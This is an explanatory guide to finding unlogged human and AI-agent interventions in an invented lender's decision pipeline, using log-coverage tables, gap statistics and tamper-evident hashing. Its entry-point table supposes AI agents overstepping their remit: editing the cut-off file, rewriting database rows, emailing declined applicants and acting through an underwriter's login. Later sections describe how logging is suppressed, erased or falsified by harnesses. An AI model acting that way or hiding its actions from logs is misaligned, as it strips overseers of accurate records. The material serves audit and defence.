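# How to detect unlogged human and AI interventions in automated decision pipelines

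## What counts as an unlogged intervention

An automated decision pipeline is a series of steps, mostly carried out by software, that takes a case from input data to an action. Lenders use such pipelines to process loan applications, and insurers use them to process claims. Most pipelines keep an audit log, a record of who did what and when, so that people can check the work later. An intervention is an action from outside the pipeline's normal run that changes a decision or what produces it. It can come from an underwriter, an engineer's repair script, or an AI agent, which is a system built on a language model that chooses its own actions and carries them out through tools over many steps. An intervention is unlogged if the log that should record it has no entry for it, or has an entry under the wrong name.

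Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events. The requirement applies from December 2027 to a list of uses that includes credit scoring. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, points out that the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim. A firm can therefore keep a log and still be unable to prove that a person approved every exception.

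The worked examples all use one invented lender, which receives 10,000 loan applications a day. Software collects each applicant's income, debts and credit history, and a model computes a score from them. The pipeline approves every application that scores 620 or more and declines the rest. The 620 is a cut-off score, which the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, defines for bank examiners as the point below which a lender will not extend credit (FDIC, 2024). The pipeline writes each result to a decision log. A separate loan-booking system then opens the account and pays out the money.

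On the day under examination, the decision log contains 140 overrides, which are interventions that replace the pipeline's output for one case. They make up 1.4% of the day's applications and don't need to be detected, because they are already logged. Overrides are an ordinary part of lending. The Basel Committee (2022), which sets international standards for bank supervision, requires banks that rate borrowers with models to monitor cases where human judgement overrode the model, identify the staff responsible for approving them, and track their performance separately. An auditor wants to know whether the log is missing any overrides. For example, one more applicant, with a score of 598, may have received a loan even though the log records a decline.

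### Where an intervention can enter

The lender's pipeline has five places where somebody or something can step in.

| Entry point | A person | An AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input data | A loan officer re-enters a lower debt figure to lift the score | An agent that reads payslips fills a blank income field with its own guess |
| Settings (model, cut-off, prompt) | An engineer lowers the cut-off from 620 to 600 for an afternoon | A coding agent edits the file that holds the cut-off while repairing a failing test |
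| Output for one case | An underwriter turns a decline into an approval | A review agent does the same through the underwriter's screen |
| Stored data | A database administrator changes "declined" to "approved" directly in the table | An agent with database access rewrites stuck rows to clear a queue |
| Action afterwards | A clerk pays out a loan that the pipeline declined | An agent emails an offer to a declined applicant |

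An agent that keeps memory or files between runs can also act at any of these points because of something it stored days earlier.

Good evidence of interventions in input data comes from a real lender similar to the invented one. *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2013) examines 242,011 consumer loan applications at a major European bank that scored applicants on hard numbers alone. Loan officers could not override a rejection, but they could change the numbers and ask for a new score. The bank's system ran 442,255 scoring trials, or 1.83 per application. In May 2009, one officer entered an applicant with €23,000 of liabilities and a monthly income of €1,900, and the system rejected the loan by one notch on the rating scale. The officer raised the income to €1,950 and cut the liabilities to €10,000, and the application passed. The officer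 then raised the liabilities to €19,000, saw the application fail again, returned them to €10,000 and booked the loan.

Some re-entry is surely honest correction. But after controls for the loan, the customer and the officer, one standard deviation more trials was associated with a 10–15% higher default rate, which would be unlikely if officers were only fixing typing errors. The later journal version, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), puts the cost to the bank at 1.5 percentage points of return on equity. Forbidding overrides did not stop interventions at this bank, because officers still controlled what went into the model.

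A change of settings affects every case that follows it. If an engineer lowers the lender's cut-off to 600 for an afternoon, the pipeline approves everyone who scores between 600 and 619, and each of those approvals looks like a routine result in the log. If the pipeline uses a language model, the model's prompt (its standing instructions) is a setting too. Fortune (2025) reported that in February 2025 an employee of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok without asking anyone, believing that the change would help. Users noticed the change because xAI let them view the prompt. Three months later somebody changed a Grok prompt again, and according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), xAI admitted that the change had bypassed its review process. A lender that uses a language model to read documents is vulnerable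 to the same kind of change.

Writing directly to stored data bypasses the application and any logging it does. *RADAR* (Nissan and Wagner, 2026), which presents a method for finding unlogged database changes, describes three ways an engineer who deploys software could make such changes. The engineer could turn logging off in the configuration and restore it afterwards, install a version of the program that hides its own writes, or run a separate script against the database file.

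A decision log can be accurate even when an intervention follows the decision. If the pipeline declines an applicant who scored 598 and somebody pays the money out anyway, the log correctly records the decline, and an auditor who reads only that log will find nothing wrong.

### How the record goes missing

Auditors distinguish a log's completeness from its integrity. A log is complete if it has an entry for every event, and it has integrity if nobody has changed or removed an entry after it was written. The usual protections for logs guard integrity, but most of the ways an intervention can go missing from a log affect its completeness.

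Sometimes no part of the system records an action. *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*, by an employee of the security firm Pistachio, describes a case in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. Copilot normally left an audit entry when it summarised a file, but not if the user asked it to leave out the link to the file. The employee found the fault by accident while trying to trigger log entries for a product test, so other users had probably set it off by accident too. Microsoft has since fixed it. Reading a file changes no decision, but the same fault in a tool that writes data would hide an intervention.

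The software that runs an AI agent can also intervene without logging it. This software, often called a harness, passes the model's requests to the tools and writes the trajectory, a record of the agent's reasoning steps, actions and tool results. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran SWE-agent, a widely used harness, exactly as its developers released it. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Rejections for this reason or for an invalid argument left gaps in 19 of 28 runs with one vendor's model. The gaps were unintentional, but each trajectory looked complete.

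A record can also be created but lost while being written to the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) found that when several processes wrote to one log at the same time, the log silently lost 9.66% of records with two writers and 31.32% with eight. Those figures come from one system and will not carry over to others, but a lender with several scoring servers and one shared log file could lose records in the same way.

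Suppression means stopping the logging during the intervention. *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches* (Wagner, Rasin et al., 2017) describes a fictional administrator of a criminal-records database who turns off the audit log, deletes her own conviction, and turns the log back on. The log has no record of the deletion, although all its entries are genuine.

Even when logging is on, someone can erase the entry later. Wagner and colleagues show that in several common databases, the audit log is a table or text file that an administrator can edit. Systems can also delete records by design. The European bank's official systems kept only the last scoring trial for each application and deleted the earlier ones, including the figures that loan officers had first entered. Most loan officers did not know that one little-used risk-management system kept every trial. The study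 would have been impossible without that system.

Finally, an intervention may be logged under the wrong name. If the lender's review agent works through an underwriter's login, the log records its override as the underwriter's. The count of 140 is still correct, but the override is attributed to the wrong party. In Britain's Post Office Horizon scandal, support staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts that looked like the branch's own. Zhao gives an invented teaching example in which the kind of fault is unclear. A mail gateway lists four external emails with attachments from an agent's account, but the agent's signed log lists only three. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have sent the email from the same account.

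A log entry can also be present and correctly attributed but of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that calls a database, where the log records the call but omits the query and the data returned. The intervention is logged, but badly. NIST, the US standards institute, defines an *audit trail* in its glossary as a record detailed enough to reconstruct the sequence of events, and this entry falls short of that.

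### Repairs and emergency fixes

Many unlogged interventions are authorised. Suppose a queue jams at the lender, and the on-call engineer, who has permission to fix it, corrects forty rows directly in the database. The only record is a repair ticket in another system. An auditor who later compares the database with the decision log will find forty changes missing from the log. The auditor has found a fault in the record-keeping, but doesn't yet know whether anyone did anything wrong.

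Ordinary maintenance can also leave unlogged changes, since some databases let administrators switch off logging during large imports to save time. Nissan and Wagner therefore sort writes to a database file into normal, maintenance and suspicious. Maintenance writes have an approved change ticket and a declared migration identifier. A write is suspicious if, for example, auditing was off or a program other than the approved database service made the change. They don't use the number of writes as a test, because a legitimate migration can change more rows than a fraud does.

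Zhao is similarly careful about missing records. In the teaching case, an authorisation server loses an hour of its log during a storage migration, and no surviving record shows a permit for one email sent in that hour. Because the permit may have existed, Zhao judges the email "undecidable" and treats the lost hour as a separate finding about record-keeping.

A permitted action can still be an unlogged intervention. The loan officers at the European bank, for example, used only functions that the bank had given them.

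### Why the log cannot be its own check

If the lender's log shows 140 overrides for the day, staff may have made exactly 140, or they may have made 141, one of which was never logged. The log can be identical in both cases, so any test that uses only the log must return the same result for both and cannot tell them apart, however sophisticated it is. More generally, Zhao gives a short proof that if a claim is true in one possible history and false in another, and both leave the same records, no sound rule that uses only those records can conclude that the claim is true or that it is false.

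Cryptographic hash chains do not detect log entries that were false or incomplete when written. Each entry in a hash chain includes a digital fingerprint of the entry before it, so a later edit breaks the chain, provided that an outsider holds a copy of some fingerprint to compare. Dai and colleagues tested this by making a harness with a hash chain write a false record as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence that the model had never produced in another 14, and the chain verified in all 28.

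Detection therefore needs evidence beyond the log entries themselves. One of two possible sources is an independent record, meaning a second trace of the same events that the actor under examination could not alter. The lender's loan-booking system can serve as one. If it holds a paid-out loan for the applicant who scored 598, that conflicts with the decline in the decision log. Whether a record is independent depends on who is under suspicion. The booking system is a good check on an underwriter who has no access to it, but a poor one on an administrator who can write to both systems. For AI agents, there is often no second trace. Dai and colleagues audited sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that ran the agent.

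An intervention can also show up as a disturbance in a regular pattern. At the European bank, the number of scoring trials per application jumped right at the cut-off. When the bank tightened the cut-off from rating 14 to rating 11 in January 2009, the jump moved to the new cut-off. Honest typing errors would not be expected to cluster on the failing side of a cut-off or to move with it. Such a pattern usually points to a group of cases without showing which ones someone altered, so it is weaker evidence than a matched pair of records, though it is sometimes the only evidence available.

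If log entries are numbered, a missing number suggests a missing entry. RFC 5848, an internet standard for signed log messages, lets a recipient detect messages lost in transit. But *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (2026) notes that the standard does not specify which steps should generate a message. If a lender's payout screen never writes an entry for a manual payment, the numbering has no gap. To notice the missing entry, an auditor needs a list of the steps that should leave a record.

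## Listing every way a decision can be changed, and the record each should leave

When listing the steps that should leave a record, it is safer to start from the stored decision and work backwards to everything that could have written it. The lender's own pipeline diagram is a poor starting point because it shows only the normal run.

### Tracing a decision backwards

The lender stores each decision as "approved" or "declined" in a field of a database table. The auditor first checks the database's permission settings to see which accounts can write to that field, since staff may not know about accounts they never use. Suppose the pipeline team expects two accounts, one for the scoring software and one for the underwriters' screen, and the database lists nine. The other seven are an emergency account and the accounts of three database administrators, a nightly job that expires old offers,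 the software vendor's support staff, and an engineer who left the company in spring.

The auditor then finds out who can use each account. The scoring software's password is in a configuration file that fourteen engineers can read. Any of them could log in as the scoring software and change a decision, and the log would record the change under the software's account.

The same search then covers the scoring software's inputs: an income, a debt figure, a credit history, a model file and a cut-off. Different people and programs can write to each of these. Incomes come from the intake software, the loan officers' screen, an agent that reads payslips, and a spreadsheet in which staff type incomes they have confirmed by phone. Nine people can edit the spreadsheet and so change loan decisions, although none of them has an account on the decision database.

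The auditor is searching a directed graph. Each person, account, program, file and setting is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if A can change B or log in as B. The auditor starts a list with only the decision, adds every node with an arrow into something already on the list, and stops when a full pass adds nothing new. Where a supplier such as a credit bureau takes over from the lender, the auditor notes the supplier and which changes it has agreed to report. The auditor runs a second search from the payout and the offer letter, because somebody can pay out a declined loan without changing the decision.

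Some paths are easy to miss:

- Emergency accounts give an engineer full access during an outage. They can sit unused for months, so a list built from recent logins will leave them out.
- Support staff may connect through a remote-access tool that doesn't use their names. The Horizon branches had this problem.
- A database console lets a person type commands straight into the database, bypassing every screen that would have asked for a reason.
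- A feature switch turns part of a program on or off without a new release. One switch might send a twentieth of applicants to a trial model, and if an outside company hosts the switches, the database permissions won't reveal it.
- An AI agent that works through an employee's login has no account of its own, so the lender's review agent is not among the nine. The auditor can look for agents in the lender's bills from model providers and in its network traffic to them. An agent can write wherever its tools can write. If one tool runs any database command, the agent can do whatever that database account can do, even if its prompt tells it to do less.

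It also helps to ask staff how they fixed the last ten stuck applications. Their answers may include workarounds that no permission setting shows.

### The coverage table

The search can produce hundreds of arrows, so the auditor groups them into rows by the records they should leave. Three administrators who use the same console go in one row. The lender has eight rows after grouping.

| Path | Expected log entry | Independent record | Who can alter each | Retention |
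| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwriter uses the override screen | Override in the decision log | Account in the loan-booking system | Log: database administrators. Booking: finance staff | Log: 5 years. Booking: life of the loan plus 5 years |
| Loan officer re-enters income or debts | | Payslips and the credit bureau's reply | Documents: archive staff | Documents: 5 years |
| Engineer changes the cut-off or a feature switch | Old and new value in the settings log | Hourly copy of all settings | Log: platform engineers. Copy: security team | Log: 30 days. Copy: 100 days |
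| Administrator uses the database console | Command in the database's audit log | Copy of the audit log on another server | Log: database administrators. Copy: security team | Log: 30 days. Copy: 1 year |
| Engineer uses the emergency account | Password withdrawal in the password vault's log | Repair ticket | Log: vault administrators. Ticket: on-call engineers | Log: 1 year. Ticket: 3 years |
| Staff edit the spreadsheet of phoned-in incomes | "File loaded", with the number of rows | | Log: platform engineers | Log: 90 days |
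| Review agent uses an underwriter's login | Override under the underwriter's name | Model provider's record of requests | Log: database administrators. Requests: model provider | Log: 5 years. Requests: 30 days |
| Vendor's support staff connect remotely | | Firewall record of the connection | Firewall: network team | Firewall: 14 days |

The empty cells are findings even before anyone examines a decision. When a loan officer re-enters an income, the software overwrites the old figure and logs nothing, so an auditor can't find the change in the decision log. The auditor can compare the final figures with the payslips, but can't tell how many attempts the officer made.

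The spreadsheet has a log entry, but there is nothing to check it against. The log might show that a file with 212 rows arrived at 14:00, but the file would still have 212 rows if somebody had raised one of the incomes beforehand. The lender doesn't record the phone calls, and the next upload replaces the file. An auditor who finds no altered incomes on this path therefore can't conclude that there were none.

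A full row can also be weak. On-call engineers both use the emergency account and write the repair tickets, so the tickets are not an independent record of what they did. The copy of the database's audit log protects entries from later deletion, but if an administrator turns logging off before making a change, there is no entry to copy. For that path, the lender needs a record that doesn't pass through the audit log, such as the one in the loan-booking system, which at least shows who received money.

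An auditor can compare two records only while both exist, so the shorter of their retention periods, listed in the retention column, limits how far back the comparison can go. If the lender audits its settings every quarter but keeps the settings log for 30 days, the log covers only about a third of the quarter at each audit. If an engineer lowered the cut-off to 600 for an afternoon ten weeks before an audit, the hourly copies would still show the change, but the log entry naming the engineer would be gone. Keeping the settings log for 100 days would fix this and is probably the cheapest repair in the table.

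### What an override entry should contain

A path can leave a log entry with too little detail to use. Seven fields are enough for an auditor to check an ordinary override. The example is one of the lender's 140 logged overrides.

| Field | Example | What the auditor can do with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Case | Application 48213 | Find the same application in the booking system |
| Actor | Underwriter 27, through her own login | Question the right person and count overrides by person |
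| Authority | Senior underwriters may approve scores of 600 or more | Separate permitted overrides from the rest |
| Time | 14:07:32, from the server's clock | Line the override up with other records |
| Value before and after | Declined, then approved | Recover the pipeline's own output |
| Reason | Payslip shows a second job missing from the income field | Check the explanation against the document |
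| System version | Model 7.2, cut-off 620, score 611 | Re-run the decision |

The actor field should record both the actor and the login, because the two differ when the review agent works through an underwriter's login. Records of agents' actions need additional fields, such as one for what the agent had in memory.

The software should fill in the time and the old value. If the underwriter types them, the entry is only her account of what happened. The software should also write the override and its log entry as one database transaction, so either both succeed or neither does. A full disk or a crashed logging service then blocks the override instead of leaving it unlogged. This protects only the override screen, since an administrator at the console can still change the decision without writing an entry.

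A script that repairs forty rows should leave forty entries, or one entry that lists all forty cases with their old and new values. A change of cut-off isn't tied to a single case, so its entry should give the start and end times instead. If every routine decision also records its system version, a cut-off set to 600 for one afternoon will show up in each decision made that afternoon, even after the settings log has expired.

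### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act covers logs in Articles 12, 19 and 26 and human oversight in Article 14. The lender's deadline was originally in August 2026, but National Law Review reports that the Omnibus, an amending regulation that took effect in July 2026, moved it to 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that technical standards and national supervisory frameworks had arrived late, which made compliance harder than expected.

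The Omnibus did not change the wording of these four articles, but its final text exempts some older systems. The Act covers a high-risk system already in service on the deadline only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. If the lender's scoring model goes live in November 2027 and its design stays the same, the Act's logging duties may never apply to it.

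*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires that systems be able to keep records automatically throughout their life. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as systems that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must identify the people who verified each result. The article has no such list for a lender's logs. The appliedAI Institute, which publishes engineering guidance on the Act, advises firms to decide what to record based on their own risk assessment and the system's purpose.

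Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard, override or reverse its output, but it doesn't require anyone to log when they do. A lender could comply by providing a working override button without recording who pressed it, though Article 12's more general logging duty might cover the gap. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that where people and AI share the work, ordinary system logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles and poor handovers between people and AI, and proposes a minimum record of their interactions. This is researchers' reading of the law, and regulators may adopt a narrower one.

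Article 19 requires the provider to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The lender is both if it built its own model. Under the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, regulated financial institutions keep these logs as part of the documents that financial law already requires. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, reproduces a similar rule under which a financial institution meets its monitoring duty by following its existing governance rules.

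Both retention duties cover only logs that the AI system generates automatically and that the firm controls. In the lender's table, that probably includes the decision log. It excludes the firewall record, the repair tickets and the password vault, and the lender may not control the model provider's request record. The Act would therefore allow a lender to keep its decision log for the full six months but delete most of the records that could show the log to be wrong.

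None of the four articles expressly requires anyone to search for missing entries. The most direct guidance on overrides is the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. The checklist calls for institutions to record and analyse every override, state in operators' task descriptions that they may override the system, and audit decision logs periodically. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions and does not bind lenders.

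It also suggests sampling the logs, for example 10% of them, and including both positive and negative outcomes. At the lender, that would mean 1,000 decisions a day. The declined applicant who scored 598 and received a loan anyway would have a one in ten chance of being in the sample. Even if that case were sampled, the reviewer would notice the problem only by also checking the loan-booking system.

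### Journal entries and trading orders

Financial auditors have dealt with this problem for longer. An employee who types a manual journal entry into a company's accounts changes the result outside the routine process, as an override does. Managers can use such entries to inflate profits, and auditors call this management override of controls.

The international auditing standard on fraud, ISA 240, requires auditors to test journal entries on every audit, however honest the managers seem. The revised version also requires auditors to obtain evidence that they have every entry for the period. They must therefore look for missing records, a duty the AI Act does not impose. According to the IAASB (2025), which writes the standard, the revision applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, so it will first apply to the 2027 accounts of a company whose year starts in January.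 ICAP, Pakistan's accountancy institute, tells its members they will have to examine journal entries and unusual transactions more closely.

In the United States, a similar standard from the audit regulator PCAOB, AS 2401, directs auditors to examine journal entries for signs of fraud, such as entries by people who don't normally make them, or entries at the end of a period with little explanation. A separate PCAOB standard on audit evidence requires auditors to check that a company's list of entries is complete.

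Missing entries are fairly easy to detect in accounts, because an account's opening balance plus all its entries must equal its closing balance. The lender can similarly check its applications by comparing the number received with the number decided. This comparison won't reveal an unlogged override, because an override turns a decline into an approval without changing either number.

Exchanges track human intervention by labelling every order. CME Group, which runs large US futures exchanges, requires the sender of an electronic order to mark it as manual or automated. EU trading rules require order records to include one code for the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision and another for the person or algorithm responsible for executing it. Trading venues must keep these records for five years.

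The lender could copy this by requiring a manual or automated label on every decision. Its decision log now gets an extra entry when somebody overrides the pipeline, so no entry can mean either that nobody intervened or that the entry was lost. With a label on every decision, a lost label would show up as a blank. A false label would still look normal, however. The exchange rules rely on the sender to label orders correctly, so finding false labels requires a separate check.

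### How inventories fail

A coverage table can be wrong because the people who filled it in thought the organisation had logs that didn't exist. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes investigations into AI tools that employees used without approval. Her team has often asked an organisation for logs, only to hear three days later that nobody could find them or that the organisation had never stored them. Some organisations wrongly believed they were logging certain events. She calls this one of the most consistent things her team sees.

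This account comes from one firm and gives no counts, and organisations that call in incident responders may have worse logs than most. Still, it suggests that auditors should leave a cell in the coverage table empty until they have seen a real log entry from the past week. A stronger test is to make a harmless change through each path and check that it was logged. Asking staff whether a log exists isn't enough, since the staff in Wityak's account would have said yes.

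According to the IAPP, a professional body for privacy staff, most mid-sized companies have a retention policy, but they often can't prove that it covers a particular AI system or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. An auditor can test this by asking for the log for a specific day and timing how long it takes to arrive.

AI agents and plugins make the gaps more likely. SC Media, a security trade publication, reports that AI embedded in coding tools and in automations between online services often leaves no logs, or logs that security software can't use. A lender can add such a path just by installing a plugin, without anyone thinking to update the table. The EDPS checklist asks institutions to review their oversight procedures whenever they update the automated system, and they could review the table at the same time.

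Short retention causes a different failure, in which the system logs an event but deletes the record before investigators can use it. Wityak says the first records to disappear are usually the firewall's records of connections to AI platforms, which are often the clearest evidence of what data left and when. These are frequently gone before her team arrives. If evidence exists only in the memory of an employee's computer, anything the employee does on that machine risks overwriting it.

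Suppose a declined applicant complains to the lender, six weeks after the decision, that someone tampered with her application. The firewall record of any vendor connection on the day of the decision has been gone for four weeks, and the settings log and the model provider's record of the agent's requests for about twelve days. The decision log is intact and will be kept for years. An auditor should therefore stop automatic deletion as soon as a suspicion arises, before any analysis, and copy the records with the shortest retention first.

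## Testing the log for missing entries

Once the records are copied, the auditor can start with the easiest tests, which look for gaps in the log itself. A single database query can find some gaps, and any gap is worth explaining, but finding none doesn't prove that the log is complete.

### Numbers, counts and heartbeats

The lender's software numbers the entries in the decision log consecutively. The day's 10,000 applications and 140 overrides should produce 10,140 entries. If the first entry is number 3,500,001 and the last is number 3,510,143, the numbers cover 10,143 entries, so three are missing.

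A missing number often has an innocent cause. A database usually assigns the number before it finishes saving the entry. If the save fails, for example because a connection dropped, the database undoes the whole transaction but doesn't reuse the number, because later numbers may already be taken. Databases that reserve numbers in blocks can also lose the rest of a block when they restart. The auditor therefore checks the application's error log for a failed save or a restart at the time of each gap. To avoid these innocent gaps, the lender can have a single process number the entries after the database has saved them.

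Numbering the entries won't reveal an event that never reached the log, because that event never got a number. It also won't reveal entries cut from the end of the log, because no later number remains to show a gap.

Comparing the number of entries sent with the number received covers the second case and some of the first. Each of the lender's four scoring servers can count the entries it sends, and the auditor can check that count against the log. If server 3 sent 2,512 entries and the log holds 2,498 from it, 14 went missing on the way. This would catch the silent losses that occur when several processes write to one log. The auditor should compare each server separately and remove duplicates first, since an entry that arrived twice can offset one that never arrived. The comparison still misses a payout screen that never creates an entry, because it adds nothing to either count.

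A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at fixed intervals, even when it has nothing else to report. If each server sends one a minute, the log should hold 1,440 a day from each server. A missing heartbeat means that something between the server and the log stopped working. Including the server's running count in each heartbeat exposes a loss within a minute or so instead of at the end of the day.

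But a heartbeat tests only its own route to the log. The override screen could stop logging while heartbeats from the same server continue. To test the screen, the lender could have a script override a dummy application every hour and check that the entry reaches the log.

How often a machine should send its log entries to a trusted machine depends on how soon an attacker might take it over. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, let the system's designer set this interval. A machine that attackers might capture once a minute should send its entries at least once or twice a minute, while a safer one can wait longer.

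### Clocks and logging settings

Entry numbers and times should increase together. If an entry is numbered between two entries from 14:07 but timestamped 16:30, somebody may have rewritten it later.

Clock faults produce similar gaps. If a server's clock runs two minutes slow and then jumps forward to the right time, the log shows a false two-minute gap. A log kept in local time has an empty hour when the clocks go forward in spring. The lender can avoid the spring gap by logging in UTC, which has no seasonal clock changes, and can spot clock jumps by having the log server use its own clock to record when each entry arrives.

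In Schneier and Kelsey's design, two machines check each other's clocks by exchanging the current state of their logs along with the time. If the time received doesn't match the receiving machine's clock, that machine records both times in its own log, so changing the clock on one machine leaves evidence on the other.

Someone may also have changed what the log collects. The documentation for MySQL, a widely used database, describes settings that filter which events reach the audit log by content or account. A filter that excludes one account would leave the numbering unbroken and the heartbeats running. The lender should therefore alert people who can't change the logging settings whenever anyone else does.

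An alert is much better than a periodic check. If somebody suspended logging for ten minutes at a random time and then restored it, the lender's hourly copy of its settings would have a one in six chance of catching the change. Nissan and Wagner's design goes further than an alert and takes a snapshot of the database immediately after any unexplained switching of the audit settings, so investigators have its stored data from close to the time of the change.

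### How long a silence has to be

When nothing appears in the log for two minutes, the auditor needs to know how often that happens by chance. If events arrive independently at an average rate of r a minute, the probability of none in t minutes is

e^(−rt)

where e is about 2.718. The product rt is the number of events the auditor would expect in that time. The lender's 10,000 applications, spread evenly over 1,440 minutes, arrive at 6.94 a minute, so the auditor would expect 13.9 in two minutes. The probability of none is e^(−13.9), or about 1 in a million.

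| Pattern of arrivals | Average rate | Arrivals expected in two minutes | Probability of two silent minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evenly spread over the day | 6.94 applications a minute | 13.9 | About 1 in a million |
| Night | 0.5 applications a minute | 1 | 0.37 |
| 500 batches of 20 applications | 0.35 batches a minute | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The figure of 1 in a million applies to a single two-minute window that the auditor picked in advance. An alarm that runs all day has many more chances to go off. Each of the day's 10,000 applications starts a new wait for the next one, so the expected number of waits longer than two minutes is 10,000 × e^(−13.9), or 0.0093 a day, which is about one false alarm every 108 days. Raising the threshold to two and a half minutes would reduce this to about one every ten years.

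At night, a two-minute gap in the log is not evidence of missing entries. Even ten-minute gaps are normal. At 0.5 applications a minute, 180 arrive between midnight and six, with an average of about 1.2 gaps of ten minutes or more. A gap at night must last almost 28 minutes to be as strong evidence as a two-minute gap at the average rate.

A single rate for the whole day is therefore wrong at almost every hour. If only 180 applications arrive in those six hours, the other 9,820 arrive at about 9.1 a minute. The auditor should use several past weeks to fit a separate rate for each hour and day of the week, and treat public holidays separately. Fitting the rates to the intake system's records is safer than fitting them to the decision log, because if somebody suspends the log at three every morning, a rate fitted to it will make the gap look normal.

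The formula doesn't work when applications arrive in bursts, because the arrivals are no longer independent. Suppose the lender gets all its applications from brokers who send them in batches of 20. The average is still 6.94 applications a minute, but only 500 batches arrive in the day, and the chance that any given two minutes are silent is one half. The auditor can instead compare the silence with the longest one in the same hour on each of the past 60 similar days. If the days are alike, the chance that it is longer than all of them by luck is about 1 in 61. This is much weaker evidence than 1 in a million, but it doesn't depend on the false assumption that applications arrive independently.

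However unlikely a gap in the log appears, the auditor should check whether any applications reached the intake system during it, because without applications there would be no decisions to log. Short suspensions are harder to detect. Even if applications arrive at the same average rate all day, about 310 of the waits between them last thirty seconds or more, so a thirty-second suspension would not stand out.

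### Hash chains

None of these tests is much use against someone who can edit the log, since that person can renumber the entries and adjust the times. Hash chains and Merkle trees can expose such edits, but they take more work because the lender has to build them into its logging software before anything goes wrong.

A hash function turns text of any length into a short code called a hash. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash is 32 bytes long. Changing one character of the text gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. In the notation of Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, a hash chain follows the rule

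C_i = H(C_{i−1} ‖ X_i)

Here X_i is entry number i, H is the hash function, and ‖ joins two pieces of text end to end. Each hash depends on the new entry and the hash before it. The chain begins with an empty value.

Suppose the 5,000th entry of the day records an override, and somebody changes the underwriter's name in it. The entry no longer matches its hash, and because each hash is computed using the previous one, every later hash is wrong too. But the formula contains no secret, so somebody who can edit the file can also recompute the 5,141 hashes from that entry to the end of the day. This takes a fraction of a second, and the altered log will then pass the check.

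Schneier and Kelsey prevent this with a secret key that changes after every entry. The logging machine and a trusted machine elsewhere share a starting key. For each entry, the logging machine then takes three steps:

1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for the newest hash. Nobody can produce the right code without the key.
3. It hashes the key to get the next key, then destroys the old one.

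The trusted machine can work out every key from the starting key and so check every code. An intruder who takes over the logging machine after entry 5,000 finds only the key for entry 5,001. The intruder can't reverse the hash function in practice, so they can't recover earlier keys or forge replacements for earlier entries.

Cryptography cannot stop the intruder from deleting entries. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme only ensures that the trusted machine detects the deletion at the next contact. They note that preventing deletion takes something physical, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout, and recall that Cliff Stoll, an astronomer who tracked a computer intruder in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this reason.

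After the takeover, the intruder has valid keys and can write anything. Schneier and Kelsey add that a careful intruder could break in without leaving an entry and log a fake attack hours later, which would give investigators the wrong time for the break-in.

Storing an authentication code beside every entry also lets an intruder hide deletions at the end of the log, according to Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*. The intruder can, for example, delete the last forty entries and present the code from the entry before them as the newest one. The remaining log is consistent and passes the check. Their system, Nitro, encrypts the stored codes so that an intruder can't reuse them. Schneier and Kelsey's scheme instead ends each log file with a closing entry, which an intruder can't forge at an earlier point.

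### Merkle trees and the outside copy

Checking one entry in a hash chain takes a lot of data, because the auditor needs everything between that entry and the latest hash. Crosby and Wallach calculate that proving one randomly chosen event is in a hash-chained log of 80 million events would take 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 MB. Their tree-based prototype needs about 3 KB for the same proof.

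A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs. In a log of eight entries, the software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the software gives the auditor the hash of entry 4, the combined hash of entries 1 and 2, and the combined hash of entries 5 to 8.

The auditor hashes entry 3 and combines the result with the hash of entry 4. She combines that with the hash for entries 1 and 2, and then with the hash for entries 5 to 8. If the result equals the root she already holds, entry 3 was in the log with exactly that content.

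Each extra level doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. Thirteen levels hold 8,192 entries and fourteen hold 16,384, so a proof for one entry in a log of 10,000 needs about 14 hashes, or 448 bytes at 32 bytes each. Crosby and Wallach's proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes because they also cover the path to the newest entry.

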